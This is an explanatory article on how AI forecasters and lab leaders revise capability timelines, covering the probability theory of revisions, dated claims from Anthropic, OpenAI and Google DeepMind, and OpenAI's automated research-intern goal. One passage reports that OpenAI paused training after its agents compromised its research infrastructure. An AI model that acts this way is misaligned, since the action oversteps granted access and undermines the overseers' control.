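# How AI labs and forecasters revise their forecasts of AI capabilities

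## What a capability forecast is and how a revision can be judged

A capability forecast is a statement about when artificial intelligence (AI) will be able to do a specified thing, such as write software without human programmers or match the best human experts. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other companies that build the most advanced systems make such forecasts, as do independent researchers, survey panels and users of forecasting websites. The forecasts matter for safety as well as business, because a company that needs a year to build a safeguard has to know a year ahead that it will need one.

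Forecasters revise these dates often, and sometimes by decades. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher now at the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, has left an unusually full record. In 2018 his published odds implied a 50% chance of AI as good as top human experts by about 2070. By the end of 2022 he had moved that date to 2027, and by January 2026 he had moved it later, to the end of 2030, according to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. Some such changes correct errors, but others may reflect new information or only the passage of time. Telling these apart takes a little probability theory.

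### Milestone, date and probability

A complete forecast names a milestone, a date and a probability. In 2024 Aidan McLaughlin, posting as Aidan McLau, gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's "o-series" models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics in 2025. *2025 in AI predictions*, a yearly collection of forecasts, marks this one false. The miss is little evidence about his skill as a forecaster, since four in ten sound 60% forecasts will fail, but the forecast was specific enough to check. The same collection includes the announcement "ASI by 2026 or 2027 confirmed" (ASI is artificial superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability), which has no probability and no definition that a reader could check.

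Milestones are harder to define than dates. "Artificial general intelligence", or AGI, roughly means AI with the range of human intellectual ability, but nearly every forecaster sets the threshold differently. In *Broad timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside, which is easy to see from the valley, though hikers climbing into it cannot say at which step they entered. A change of date therefore counts as a revision only if the milestone stayed the same.

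A single forecast date summarizes a spread of probability over many years. Ord gives the example of Kokotajlo's forecast from early 2026 for an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The most likely single year, the *modal date*, was 2028, but Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance that the milestone would arrive by then. The *median date*, by which he thought arrival as likely as not, was 2030. His 80% interval ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. The distribution is lopsided because the milestone cannot arrive in the past but can be delayed almost without limit, and the long tail of late dates makes the median later than the mode.

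So "2028" and "2030" were both fair summaries of one belief, and a journalist who heard the first in March and the second in April could have reported a delay when the forecast had not changed. A third option is the average date, but *What do you mean by a two year AGI timeline* points out that it is undefined for anyone who thinks AGI might never come, which is a good reason to prefer the median. Ord doubts that any single number is enough, because most people treat a named year as a deadline, after which they can complain if nothing has happened.

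### Goals, scenarios and sales claims

Other kinds of statement, such as goals, often circulate as forecasts. A goal states what an organisation will try to do. When Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the company was setting its sights on superintelligence, he announced a goal without giving a date or probability. Companies sometimes date their goals, and a dated goal is some evidence of what they think is possible, since few managers would publish a target they thought impossible. But a target meant to stretch the staff may be much earlier than anyone's median forecast, and a company can miss a target because it changed its priorities.

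A scenario is a story about one path the future could take. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) narrate the arrival of superhuman AI period by period, with a fictional company at the centre. Eli Lifland, a co-author, said on episode 50 of the podcast AXRP (2026) that they wanted the story to be as plausible as possible for its level of detail, knowing that vague statements are more likely to be true. Ten independent details that are each 90% likely have only a 35% chance of all being true. *AI 2027* is hard to classify because it states predictive accuracy as its goal but also calls its story one of many possible futures. The title gives its modal year, the single most likely one, but several newspapers later compared that year with a median and reported the difference as a postponement.

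Sales claims are harder to check. Mustafa Suleyman, then head of Microsoft's AI division, said in 2025 that AI able to act over "infinitely long time horizons" would "basically" exist by the end of the following year. He had such systems to sell, and no observation could settle what "basically" infinite means. A commercial interest does not make a claim false, and company leaders see evidence that nobody else does, so the more useful test is whether an outsider could check the milestone. OpenAI's 2025 statement that it expected AI to make "very small discoveries" in 2026 only partly passes this test. It includes a date and an admission that the company could be wrong, but readers have to guess how small a discovery may be.

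### What outsiders can see

Companies keep most of their internal forecasts secret. The public record consists of executives' statements, published goals, safety policies, assessments by outside bodies and occasional glimpses of a company's methods. Some of what researchers say privately also reaches it. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026) gave slight weight to the views of some company researchers who, in public and in private, expected automated AI research sooner than the group did.

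When an executive's public date moves, outsiders usually cannot tell whether the company's own expectation moved with it. The evaluation organisation METR, which measures what AI systems can do, got closer than most. It spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic in 2026, with access to internal data and interviews with staff, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026). METR concluded that changes in the growth of computing power for training could not explain a recent acceleration in Anthropic's progress. The public version of its report leaves out the specific evidence, so readers cannot check an important step in the reasoning. METR was also estimating the pace of progress, which is one input to a forecast.

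### Calibration and the average revision

A forecaster is *calibrated* if events to which she gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and so on for other probabilities. Weather forecasting is the usual example, and Dawid's *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982) uses it throughout, because a weather forecaster issues a probability every day and soon learns the outcome. Forecasters of advanced AI have far fewer resolved questions to be judged on. A forecaster can also be perfectly calibrated without being useful. Where it rains on 30% of days, someone who gives a 30% chance of rain every morning is calibrated but doesn't help anyone tell which days are more likely to be wet.

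Still, calibration constrains how forecasts may change. Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone a 30% chance of arriving by the end of 2028. A company is about to release a new model. She thinks there is a 1 in 4 chance that it will be good enough to raise her forecast to 60%, and a 3 in 4 chance that it will disappoint and lower her forecast to 20%. Her average forecast after the release is then

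0.25 × 60 + 0.75 × 20 = 15 + 15 = 30.

A forecaster's probability today should equal the average of the probabilities she expects to hold after seeing new evidence. For example, say she gives each of 100 AI capability milestones a 30% chance of arriving. New evidence then raises her forecast to 60% for 25 of them, and 15 of those arrive. It lowers her forecast to 20% for the other 75, and 15 of those arrive too. The total is 30 out of 100, which matches her original forecast. If she had expected her revised forecasts to average 40%, she would already have had grounds to forecast 40%.

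Mathematicians call a sequence of probabilities a martingale if E[*p*ₜ₊₁ | everything known today] = *p*ₜ, where *p*ₜ is today's probability and E is the average over what might happen next. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) uses this property to build statistical tests of forecasters.

A forecaster can sometimes predict the direction of her next revision, but she should not be able to predict a change on average. The forecaster above will revise downwards three times in four, but the rarer upward revision is larger, so her expected change is zero. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives an extreme case. A man who is 99% sure who won an election, and is about to open the newspaper, can be 99% sure that his confidence will rise by one percentage point, with a 1% chance that it will fall by 99 points. People often state the rule too strongly.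 *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023 − 2026*, for example, says that good reasoners should not be able to predict which direction they will update.

In *Rational predictions often update predictably*, Lewis (2023) argues that such lopsidedness is normal. Someone who thinks an event is likely should expect most new evidence to support it, and so should expect to raise their forecast slightly many times and occasionally lower it sharply. A run of revisions in one direction on a single question is therefore weak evidence that the forecaster is bad. Lewis recommends checking calibration over many questions, including whether later forecasts on the same question are more underconfident than the first ones.

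The size of a revision can be more informative than its direction. Carlsmith notes that forecasters should give at most a 1 in *x* chance that their probability will grow *x*-fold. If a 5% forecast had better than a 1 in 10 chance of becoming 50%, that possibility alone would raise the average of the possible future forecasts above 5%. One forecaster who goes from 5% to 50% may have been unlucky, but if a group does so repeatedly on reasonably independent questions, its early forecasts were too low.

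### Why dates slide as time passes

All of this applies to the probability of an event by a fixed date. The rule does not hold for median or modal dates. Suppose that, starting in 2026, a milestone has a 10% chance of arriving each year if it has not already arrived, and that the forecaster knows this chance exactly.

| Forecast | Start of 2026 | Start of 2027, if it has not arrived (90%) | Start of 2027, if it has arrived (10%) | Average of the two outcomes |
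|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of arrival by end of 2030 | 41% | 34% | 100% | 41% |
| Median year | 2032 | 2033 | 2026 | 2032.3 |
| Modal year | 2026 | 2027 | 2026 | 2026.9 |

The probability in the top row can fall or jump, but its average does not change. The median moves one year later for every year that passes without the event, even if the forecaster has made no error. The modal year is always the year just beginning, so a forecaster who reports modes will name the new year as the most likely one every January until the event happens.

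Real forecasters do not know the yearly chance of success, and this can make the median date recede faster. Epoch AI's *Grokking semi-informative priors* explains a model that treats each calendar year as a trial at building AGI with a fixed but unknown chance of success, so each failure also lowers the estimate of that chance. In the simplest version of the underlying rule, due to Laplace, the median wait after *n* failures is another *n* + 1 years, so the median date moves two years later for each year without AGI.

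The median of Kokotajlo's early-2026 forecast would also move later if time passed without the milestone arriving. By Ord's reckoning, the forecast put 28% on the presidential term that ends in January 2029, 35% on the next term, and 37% later. Suppose the milestone has not arrived by January 2029 and Kokotajlo has learned nothing else. He must then rule out the first 28%, which leaves 72%. Half of that is 36%, slightly more than the 35% on the next term, so his median would fall just after that term ends, in early 2033. It would have moved later by a little over two years, from the end of 2030, without any change in his view of how AI progress works.

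This excuse has limits. A commenter on *The case for AGI by 2030* complains that Elon Musk promised full self-driving within about a year in nearly every year from 2015 to 2025. Even if each promise had meant only a 50% chance of success, the probability of ten failures in a row would have been below one in a thousand.

Ruling out early dates as they pass can never move a median earlier, so a forecaster whose median moves *earlier* before the milestone is reached must have met new evidence or changed her reasoning. The same is true of a forecaster whose median stays at 2030 as the years pass. A single date also doesn't show how uncertain the forecaster is, which makes revisions to it hard to judge. Augenblick and Rabin show that if a forecaster reports only a changing average estimate of some quantity, with no measure of its spread, then no sequence of revisions, however wild, can be ruled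 out as irrational. Revisions are easier to judge when the forecaster reports the probability of reaching the milestone by a fixed date.

### What prompts a revision

Forecasters usually give reasons when they revise, and a few kinds recur:

- **A benchmark result.** Better scores than he expected on RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills, helped move Lifland's median for AGI from 2035 to 2032 in December 2024.
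- **A refitted trend.** In April 2026 Kokotajlo and Lifland cut their estimates of how long the task length that AI can handle takes to double, from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5.
- **An internal productivity measure.** Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, give METR's estimate of the acceleration inside Anthropic as the biggest single reason for their November revision.
- **A change of model.** Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added programmers' speed-up from AI and company revenue to their methods, and their dates hardly moved.
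- **A striking achievement.** Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 so impressed Kokotajlo that he cut the task length he thought AI must reach before it could replace a company's programmers, from three years to one.

Forecasters can also come to expect slower progress when an achievement fails to appear. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025) had seen reasonable arguments that AI might handle eight-hour programming tasks by August 2025, and he revised his forecast when no such jump came.

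Several forecasters may also be reacting to the same event. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, describes many people rethinking their forecast dates after METR's report on Anthropic. If that report were wrong, those revisions would lose much of their support, however many people had made them.

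## Dates given by the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all said publicly roughly when they expect AI to match or pass the best human minds. Their statements appear in essays, interviews and a submission to the US government, and Anthropic has also polled its staff. Most of the statements include a date, but few include a probability, and the milestone often changes between statements.

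### Anthropic's early-2027 date

Anthropic has given the most specific date, for a milestone it calls "powerful AI". Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, described this milestone in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. *2025 in AI predictions* quotes the company's later wording, in which such a system would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, use any interface available to a person doing digital work, and reason on its own through tasks lasting hours, days or weeks. Amodei calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", meaning many copies working at once.

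Amodei wrote in the essay that powerful AI could come "as early as 2026" but might take much longer. In March 2025 Anthropic sent the White House its recommendations for a national AI plan, which said that powerful AI "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". In the blog post announcing those recommendations, the company wrote that "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". It credited this forecast to Amodei's essay, which says only that powerful AI could come that early. Anthropic therefore published two versions of one forecast at about the same time. "Could emerge" is compatible with a probability of perhaps 25%, while "we expect" is hard to read as less than 50%.

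In *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay, Amodei returned to the weaker form of his forecast, writing that powerful AI could be "as little as 1–2 years away" or considerably further out. He also argued, in a passage quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), that if the exponential progress of the past decade continues, it "cannot possibly be more than a few years" before AI beats humans at essentially everything. Fortune (2026) replaced "could" with "will", reporting that Amodei had written that AI as capable as all humans "will arrive within the next two years", and called this perhaps his most explicit prediction yet.

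Amodei first gave probabilities in February 2026, in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. He put 90% on a country of geniuses within ten years. He attributed half of the remaining 10% to upheavals, such as an invasion of Taiwan that destroys the chip factories, and half to tasks whose results are hard to check, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel. He also had a hunch, "more like a 50/50 thing", that it would take one to two years, or maybe one to three.

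Whether this was a revision depends on which of the March 2025 versions it is compared with. Even odds within two or three years of February 2026 imply a median date of early 2028 or early 2029. If "we expect" meant at least even odds by early 2027, the median had moved later by a year or two. If the forecast was only that powerful AI *could* come that soon, it had not changed. Amodei did not present it as a change and gave no reason for one. He repeated "2026, maybe 2027" in the same conversation, said he wouldn't be surprised to be off by a year or two, and told Patel that the technology had advanced about as he expected. The definition of powerful AI stayed the same.

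By September, Amodei sounded less sure that he had foreseen the pace of AI progress. In CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI*, he called the pace a "warning sign that we need to slow down", and CBS described a clip from the interview as him saying he hadn't appreciated how fast AI would progress. A slowdown would also make the forecast harder to score, because it can fail if Anthropic or its rivals deliberately delay a system, even if Amodei judged the technology correctly.

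As of early December 2026, the forecast period has begun, and Anthropic has announced no system that meets the whole definition. AI has come closest in mathematics. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) thinks AI is arguably already beyond human level at solving mathematical problems.

### Amodei's predictions about code

In March 2025 Amodei also made a much shorter-term forecast. He said AI would be writing "90 percent of the code" in three to six months, and "may" be writing "essentially all of the code" after twelve months. He did not say whose code he meant.

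The first deadline passed in September 2025. *2025 in AI predictions* marks the forecast false "in the relevant sense", on the grounds that the number of lines of code isn't a relevant measure. Amodei told Patel that it had come true "at least at some places", namely at Anthropic and among many developers using its models. Both can be right, since the paper is judging software in general and Amodei is describing unusually keen users, but a listener in March 2025 had no reason to think that "the code" meant Anthropic's code.

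Amodei now calls the share of lines of code written by AI "a very weak criterion", and he listed harder ones for Patel. They go from 90% of the lines to 100%, then to 90% of a software engineer's whole job (including setting up computing clusters, testing features and writing memos), then to all of today's tasks, and eventually to 90% less demand for software engineers. He said that when he predicted AI would write 90% of the lines, people thought he was predicting the 90% drop in demand. Figures from Anthropic support the distinction. In autumn 2025 its employees estimated that Claude, the company's AI model, sped them up by 20–40%, when Claude was probably writing most of the code they committed.

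The twelve-month forecast period ended in March 2026. That February, Amodei said that some Anthropic engineers no longer wrote any code, which is well short of AI writing "essentially all of the code" everywhere. But Amodei had said only that this "may" happen, so no outcome could have proved the forecast false.

### An outside examination of the 2027 date

In late 2025 an outside researcher tried to turn Anthropic's early-2027 date into a forecast that could be proved wrong before 2027. The researcher interpreted "we expect" as a probability of roughly 50%, assumed that powerful AI includes AI that can do virtually all AI research without people, and set a generous deadline of July 2027.

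The researcher then worked backwards from Anthropic's date, using the scenario *AI 2027* as a guide. The researcher judged that real AI in October 2025 was about as advanced as the scenario's AI in June 2025. In the scenario, powerful AI arrives 27 months after June 2025, around September 2027. Anthropic's date was only about 17 months after October 2025, so events would have to take roughly 60% as long as in the scenario. On that schedule, AI would fully automate research engineering by about the end of 2026.

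Existing trends pointed to much slower progress. METR's measurements of time horizon, the length of task that AI can complete, suggested that by the end of 2026 models would manage 16-hour tasks half the time and three-hour tasks 80% of the time. To meet Anthropic's date, the doubling time for time horizons would have had to be less than a month, but the researcher expected it to be five and a half months. The researcher also allowed one to four years between automating engineering and reaching powerful AI, and thought that breakthroughs large enough to break the trend came about once a decade. Based on these estimates, the researcher put the probability of powerful AI by early 2027 at around 6%.

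Some readers doubted that Anthropic believed its own date. One guessed that it was a "slightly stale 'company line'" that nobody had officially withdrawn, and expected the company to change it or stop mentioning it. Another pointed to a report that Anthropic projected $70 billion of revenue for 2028, which seemed far too little for a company that expected to have a country of geniuses by then.

The revenue argument has held up worst. Todd notes that Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year by September 2026, yet it had not reached powerful AI. The guess about the company line was half right: Amodei repeated the date three months later, but as a hunch that could be off by a year or two.

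By Todd's account, models reached a three-hour time horizon at 80% reliability in April 2026, eight months earlier than the examination had extrapolated. Todd had also expected AI company revenue to reach around $100 billion a year by May 2027, and OpenAI and Anthropic together passed that by July 2026. But the AI Futures Project's doubling times, even after it shortened them in April 2026, were still much longer than one month.

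The examination included a checkpoint for June 2026. If AI was by then making research engineers three times as fast and usually finishing multi-week tasks, the researcher would raise the 6% to about 15%. That month, Amodei said in *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026) that AI was raising productivity by 20–30%, up from 10–15% a year before. This doesn't settle whether the checkpoint was met, because faster engineers speed up research much less than proportionally. The researcher thought that even a tenfold gain might make AI progress only 70% faster. Amodei's figures also look more like impressions than measurements, since in February he had put the effect in mid-2025 at "maybe 5%" rather than 10–15%.

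The 6% estimate was probably too low, because progress was much faster than the trend it was based on. But the researcher would have called Anthropic's date unlikely even if the June checkpoint had been fully met, and that judgement still seems right.

### What Anthropic's staff expect

The researcher knew of nobody at Anthropic who gave dates as early as those of Amodei and his co-founder Jack Clark, though many there gave dates only somewhat later. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports a later poll in which 91% of responding Anthropic staff and 39% of US adults expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. The poll surveyed 1,334 staff and 10,980 adults in August 2026, according to a Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026).

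The US public and Anthropic's staff largely agreed about what AI could already do, but differed about what came next and how much time AI saves. Among US adults who use AI at work, 26% said it cuts a task to a quarter of the time or less, compared with 59% of staff. US workers thought on average that AI could do 28% of their working hours by 2030, while Anthropic's staff put their own figure at 75%. When the researchers ran the answers through Anthropic's economic model, it gave median US economic growth in 2030 of 5.4% based on the public's answers and 17.1% based on the staff's.

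The 91% is weak support for Amodei's date. It is the share of people who expect the milestone, which could be high even if each were only moderately confident. Staff could also easily expect one discovery by 2030 without expecting Nobel-level ability in most disciplines by early 2027, which is a far stronger claim. The poll does show that optimism at Anthropic extends well beyond its chief executive.

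### OpenAI's changing milestones

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has given dates for several milestones. In September 2024, he wrote in *The Intelligence Age* that superintelligence was possible "in a few thousand days". Two thousand days from then is early 2030, and three thousand is late 2032. In 2025, he said that AGI would "probably get developed during this president's term", which ends in January 2029. In June 2025, he wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that 2026 would likely bring systems that could "figure out novel insights". He also expected AI to improve as fast in the second half of the decade as in the first.

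These statements are not a revision, because Altman never gave two dates for the same milestone. Superintelligence by the early 2030s is consistent with AGI by 2029, and he defined neither milestone precisely enough for anyone to tell when it had been reached. OpenAI has since emphasized research goals, such as an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which are targets more than forecasts.

OpenAI's most checkable forecast turned out to be too slow. In 2025 the company wrote that it expected "very small discoveries" in 2026 and was "pretty confident" of "more significant discoveries" in 2028 and beyond. In September 2026 it published a solution, with a computer-checked proof, to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. Todd notes that by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. OpenAI may have given significant discoveries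 a fair chance of coming before 2028, but it would not have written "very small" if it had thought AI was likely to solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2026.

### Google DeepMind's steady dates

Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, has kept nearly the same date for about fifteen years. In a 2011 interview he gave a 10% chance of roughly human-level AI by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050. In 2025 he still gave 2028 as his 50% date, and remarked that it "now means a 50% chance of AGI in the next 3 years!"

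Legg has kept the same median date for human-level AI, which means he has revised his forecast, as anyone does who keeps a median fixed as the years pass. If he had learned only that human-level AI had not yet arrived, he would have had to rule out well over a third of his original probability by the end of 2025, and his median would have moved into the 2030s. Most of deep learning's success came in those years, which gave him good reason to think AI was closer than his 2011 forecast implied, but the unchanged date doesn't show this revision.

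Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, gives ranges rather than single dates. He told the *Wall Street Journal* in 2023 that human-level AI might be a few years away, perhaps within a decade. In 2025 he gave one estimate of "3-5 years" and another, to CNBC, of five to ten years. These ranges overlap around 2030, and he has not announced a change in his forecast.

Hassabis's definition of AGI is stricter than most. His benchmark for the shorter range was whether AI could invent a scientific hypothesis, such as "a new Riemann hypothesis", or arrive at relativity with only the information Einstein had. Proving an existing conjecture would not be enough, so the Navier–Stokes result doesn't count, since mathematicians had posed the question long before AI answered it. Hassabis and Altman could therefore disagree in 2029 about whether the same system is AGI.

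### Do the dates serve fundraising?

Critics say AI leaders give early dates to attract money. Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, and Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, describes it as a $1 trillion public company. When Todd argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a real possibility, many readers accused him of falling for "AI CEO hype". Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, makes a related criticism, that talk of apocalypse or redemption draws attention away from data centers and AI weapons while executives get rich. That could be true even if every date proved accurate. The claim about fundraising is easier to test, because dates chosen to impress investors should mostly turn out too early.

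| Forecast | Made | Due | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei: AI hard to tell from a well-educated person in an hour's talk | 2023 | 2026 | Correct, in Patel's judgement |
| Amodei: AI writes 90% of the code | March 2025 | September 2025 | True at Anthropic by February 2026; too early for code in general |
| Amodei: AI "may" write essentially all code | March 2025 | March 2026 | Too hedged to score; not true of code in general when due |
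| Anthropic: powerful AI | March 2025 | Early 2027 | Open, unlikely to be met |
| Altman: AI with novel insights | June 2025 | 2026 | Correct |
| OpenAI: "very small discoveries" | 2025 | 2026 | Too slow |
| OpenAI: "more significant discoveries" | 2025 | 2028 and beyond | Too slow; reached in 2026 |
| Altman: AGI in this presidential term | 2025 | January 2029 | Open |
| Legg: 50% chance of AGI | 2011 | 2028 | Open |
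| Hassabis: AGI in three to five years | 2025 | 2028–2030 | Open |

The resolved forecasts include misses in both directions. The forecast about code was the clearest case of a date that was too early, while OpenAI, which needed investors at least as much as Anthropic did, expected discoveries later than they came. Todd's broader scoring found that company leaders were slightly too optimistic, as what they expected in six months tended to take six to 18. The most ambitious forecasts, which would matter most to an investor, are all still unresolved.

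Patel agreed that Amodei's 2023 prediction about conversation had come true, but he was unsatisfied because he had assumed that a system that could converse that well would also automate much of white-collar work. Amodei's forecasts about employment have held up less well than those about capability. He has warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years, though Fortune (2026) reported that in May he was more open to the idea that cheaper work would create more demand for it.

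Patel also asked why Anthropic was buying less computing power than its rivals if it expected a country of geniuses within two years. Amodei answered that he was fairly sure of the technology but not of when customers would pay for it. Data centers take a year or two to build, so Anthropic has to order them before it knows what its revenue will be. Its revenue was running at about $10 billion a year at the start of 2026 and had been growing tenfold annually. At that rate it would reach $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027. Amodei said that if he bought enough computing power for $1 trillion in revenue and only $800 billion came in, nothing could save the company from bankruptcy.

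This is a coherent reason for Anthropic to spend less than Amodei's date seems to require. It would also be odd for someone exaggerating how soon the technology will arrive to tell prospective investors, as he did, that the trillions in revenue might come years later. He had guessed that growth would slow somewhat in 2026, but revenue more than tripled in the first quarter, which is about 80-fold growth at an annual rate. Amodei admitted in June that Anthropic had not planned for this. His sister Daniela Amodei, the company's president, told CNBC that colleagues had believed every year that the pace could not continue, as The Decoder reports.

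People familiar with Anthropic told the *Washington Post* that Amodei says much the same to investors as to his staff. Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026) quotes the article at length. In a 2022 internal memo, written before Anthropic had any revenue, he put the chance that AGI would destroy or permanently stunt humanity at 20 to 30 percent. The memo passage gives no date for AGI, but it makes it hard to believe that he invented his sense of urgency for the stock market.

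Sincere forecasts can still be wrong. The same article describes "culture interviews" that Anthropic used to screen recruits, even for back-office jobs, so its staff agree partly because of whom the company hired. The fundraising charge fits Google DeepMind poorly. DeepMind was a young startup in need of investors when Legg first gave 2028, but he kept the date after Google bought the company in 2014.

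The critics have a stronger case about wording. Anthropic stated its date most strongly in a blog post promoting its policy recommendations, and used the more careful "could" in the formal submission, which fewer people would read.

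## OpenAI's dated research goals and its record of pretraining loss

Besides its chief executive's predictions, OpenAI has two dated goals for automating its own research, announced in October 2025. In November 2026 it released four years of measurements of how well its models predict text. The goals show what the company was planning for, and the measurements are some of the evidence it had at the time. All the numbers come from OpenAI itself.

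### An intern by 2026, a researcher by 2028

OpenAI's goals were to have an automated "research intern" by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The automated researcher would work under human supervision to advance deep learning and alignment (getting AI to behave as people intend). Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has described the larger aim as "a whole research lab in a data center", according to Heaven's *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (2026).

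OpenAI does not specify in either definition how often the system must succeed. A system that finishes a three-day task one time in ten "can" carry it out, as can one that nearly always finishes. OpenAI also gives no task length for the automated researcher, so people could easily disagree in March 2028 about whether it exists.

On September 6, 2026, OpenAI announced that "according to our measurements" it had reached the intern goal. Three weeks later, Sam Altman told a developer conference that the company had predicted a year earlier that it would get there within 12 months (Constantin, 2026, *‘We now have an AI research intern’*). OpenAI's announcement had called it a goal. A company may be tempted to call a goal a prediction once it has met it, and can still say it was only a goal if it misses.

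OpenAI alone judged whether it had met the goal. Gear Live (2026) pointed out that the company had set the goal, written the definition, taken the measurements and published the result. The complaint about the definition is the weakest of these. Heaven had reported the few-days standard in March, six months before the deadline, so OpenAI did not invent it to fit the result. But the announcement cites no outside test, and Fortune (2026) reported only that OpenAI had reached the goal "according to its own metrics".

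### The data behind the announcement

Most of OpenAI's figures measure how much its researchers use coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run code over many steps. By mid-August 2026, its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, up from less than one before June. An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, so one agent running continuously supplies three every 24 hours.

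At the prices OpenAI charges its customers, the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day, and the heaviest-using tenth were using more than $7,000 worth. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that some were using up to $23,000 worth a day by November. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that median use in the research department was 56 times higher in June 2026 than in November 2025.

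People rarely use a tool this heavily unless it helps them, but spending and running time measure the inputs to research, not its output. The number of experiments per active experimenter, which reached a record in August, is a slightly closer measure of output. OpenAI notes that its computing power had also grown, so it is hard to tell how much of the increase came from agents. The company also offers anecdotes, including one about a team that stopped holding office hours for researchers with broken experiments because attendance had fallen.

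The best evidence on the intern goal is how often agents finish the work that researchers give them. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge this and found that success rates generally rose from January to July at several levels of difficulty. Over the last six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. At the September conference, Tejal Patwardhan, a research lead at OpenAI, said its models were completing more than a third of day-long research tasks with no human help. In November, the company reported 46% for tasks of two to four hours. Udinmwen reports that agents were also very uneven, scoring 79% on checking training runs but failing 75% of the time on complex inference code, the software that runs a finished model.

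OpenAI's definition of an intern allows for human direction, so a system that needs help can still qualify. The definition also includes tasks that take a few days, but these success figures only cover tasks of up to about a day. OpenAI probably had a system by September 2026 that sometimes finished tasks of a few days, but the published numbers don't show whether it did so often enough for a manager to rely on it.

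People at OpenAI still set the research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. High-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote. The company warns that overall progress probably won't rise as fast as its usage figures, because the work that agents can't do becomes the bottleneck. If agents did half of a researcher's job instantly and left the other half untouched, the researcher would be only twice as fast.

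### The March 2028 date

OpenAI kept the date for its second goal after reaching the first on time. Its September announcement says the company is making strong progress towards an automated researcher by March 2028, the same month it gave in 2025.

A lab's estimated chance of meeting a goal can change even if the target date doesn't. Suppose that in 2025 OpenAI gave itself a 50% chance of building the intern on time, and a 40% chance of building the automated researcher by March 2028 if the intern was on time, but only 10% if it was late. Its overall chance of meeting the March 2028 goal would then have been 25%. Building the intern by September 2026 should have raised that to 40%, with the 2028 date unchanged. OpenAI has published no such probabilities, so outsiders cannot tell whether its expectations changed.

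The company could also miss the date on purpose, since it says it will slow or stop development if it can't make a system safe enough. In the summer of 2026 it paused one stage of training on its latest models for two weeks, after discovering that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure. In August it restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons. In the training work that OpenAI analysed, the computing power used for Astra-class models fell by 59% in a week, but other models used about 85% of the computing power this freed. Restricting one model may therefore delay the larger goal by less than the drop suggests.

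In November, Pachocki wrote that an "avalanche" of fundamental advances in pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model, could conceivably come as soon as 2027. He expects AI to contribute to them, according to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026). This is the one hint that he thinks important parts of AI research could speed up before 2028, but "could conceivably" might mean a 10% chance, so it is hardly a revision of the March 2028 date. Pachocki published unusually detailed evidence along with the statement.

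### How pretraining loss works

During pretraining, developers train a model on a vast amount of text to predict each *token*, a word or piece of a word, from the ones before it. They then train the resulting base model further to reason, follow instructions and use tools. Pretraining loss measures how badly the base model predicts text it was not trained on.

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the loss calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester gives the model the first three words, looks up the probability the model assigned to "chocolate", and takes the negative natural logarithm. A probability of 50% gives a loss of 0.69, 25% gives 1.39, and 100% gives zero. The tester does the same for every token in the test and averages the results. This average is also called the log-perplexity.

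The test text has to be new to the model, which could otherwise score well by memorising. OpenAI uses its private internal codebase. In *GPT 4.5*, a set of notes on that model, OpenAI staff call this codebase "a very good held out", meaning a test set that they know is not on the internet. However, nobody outside the company can repeat the test.

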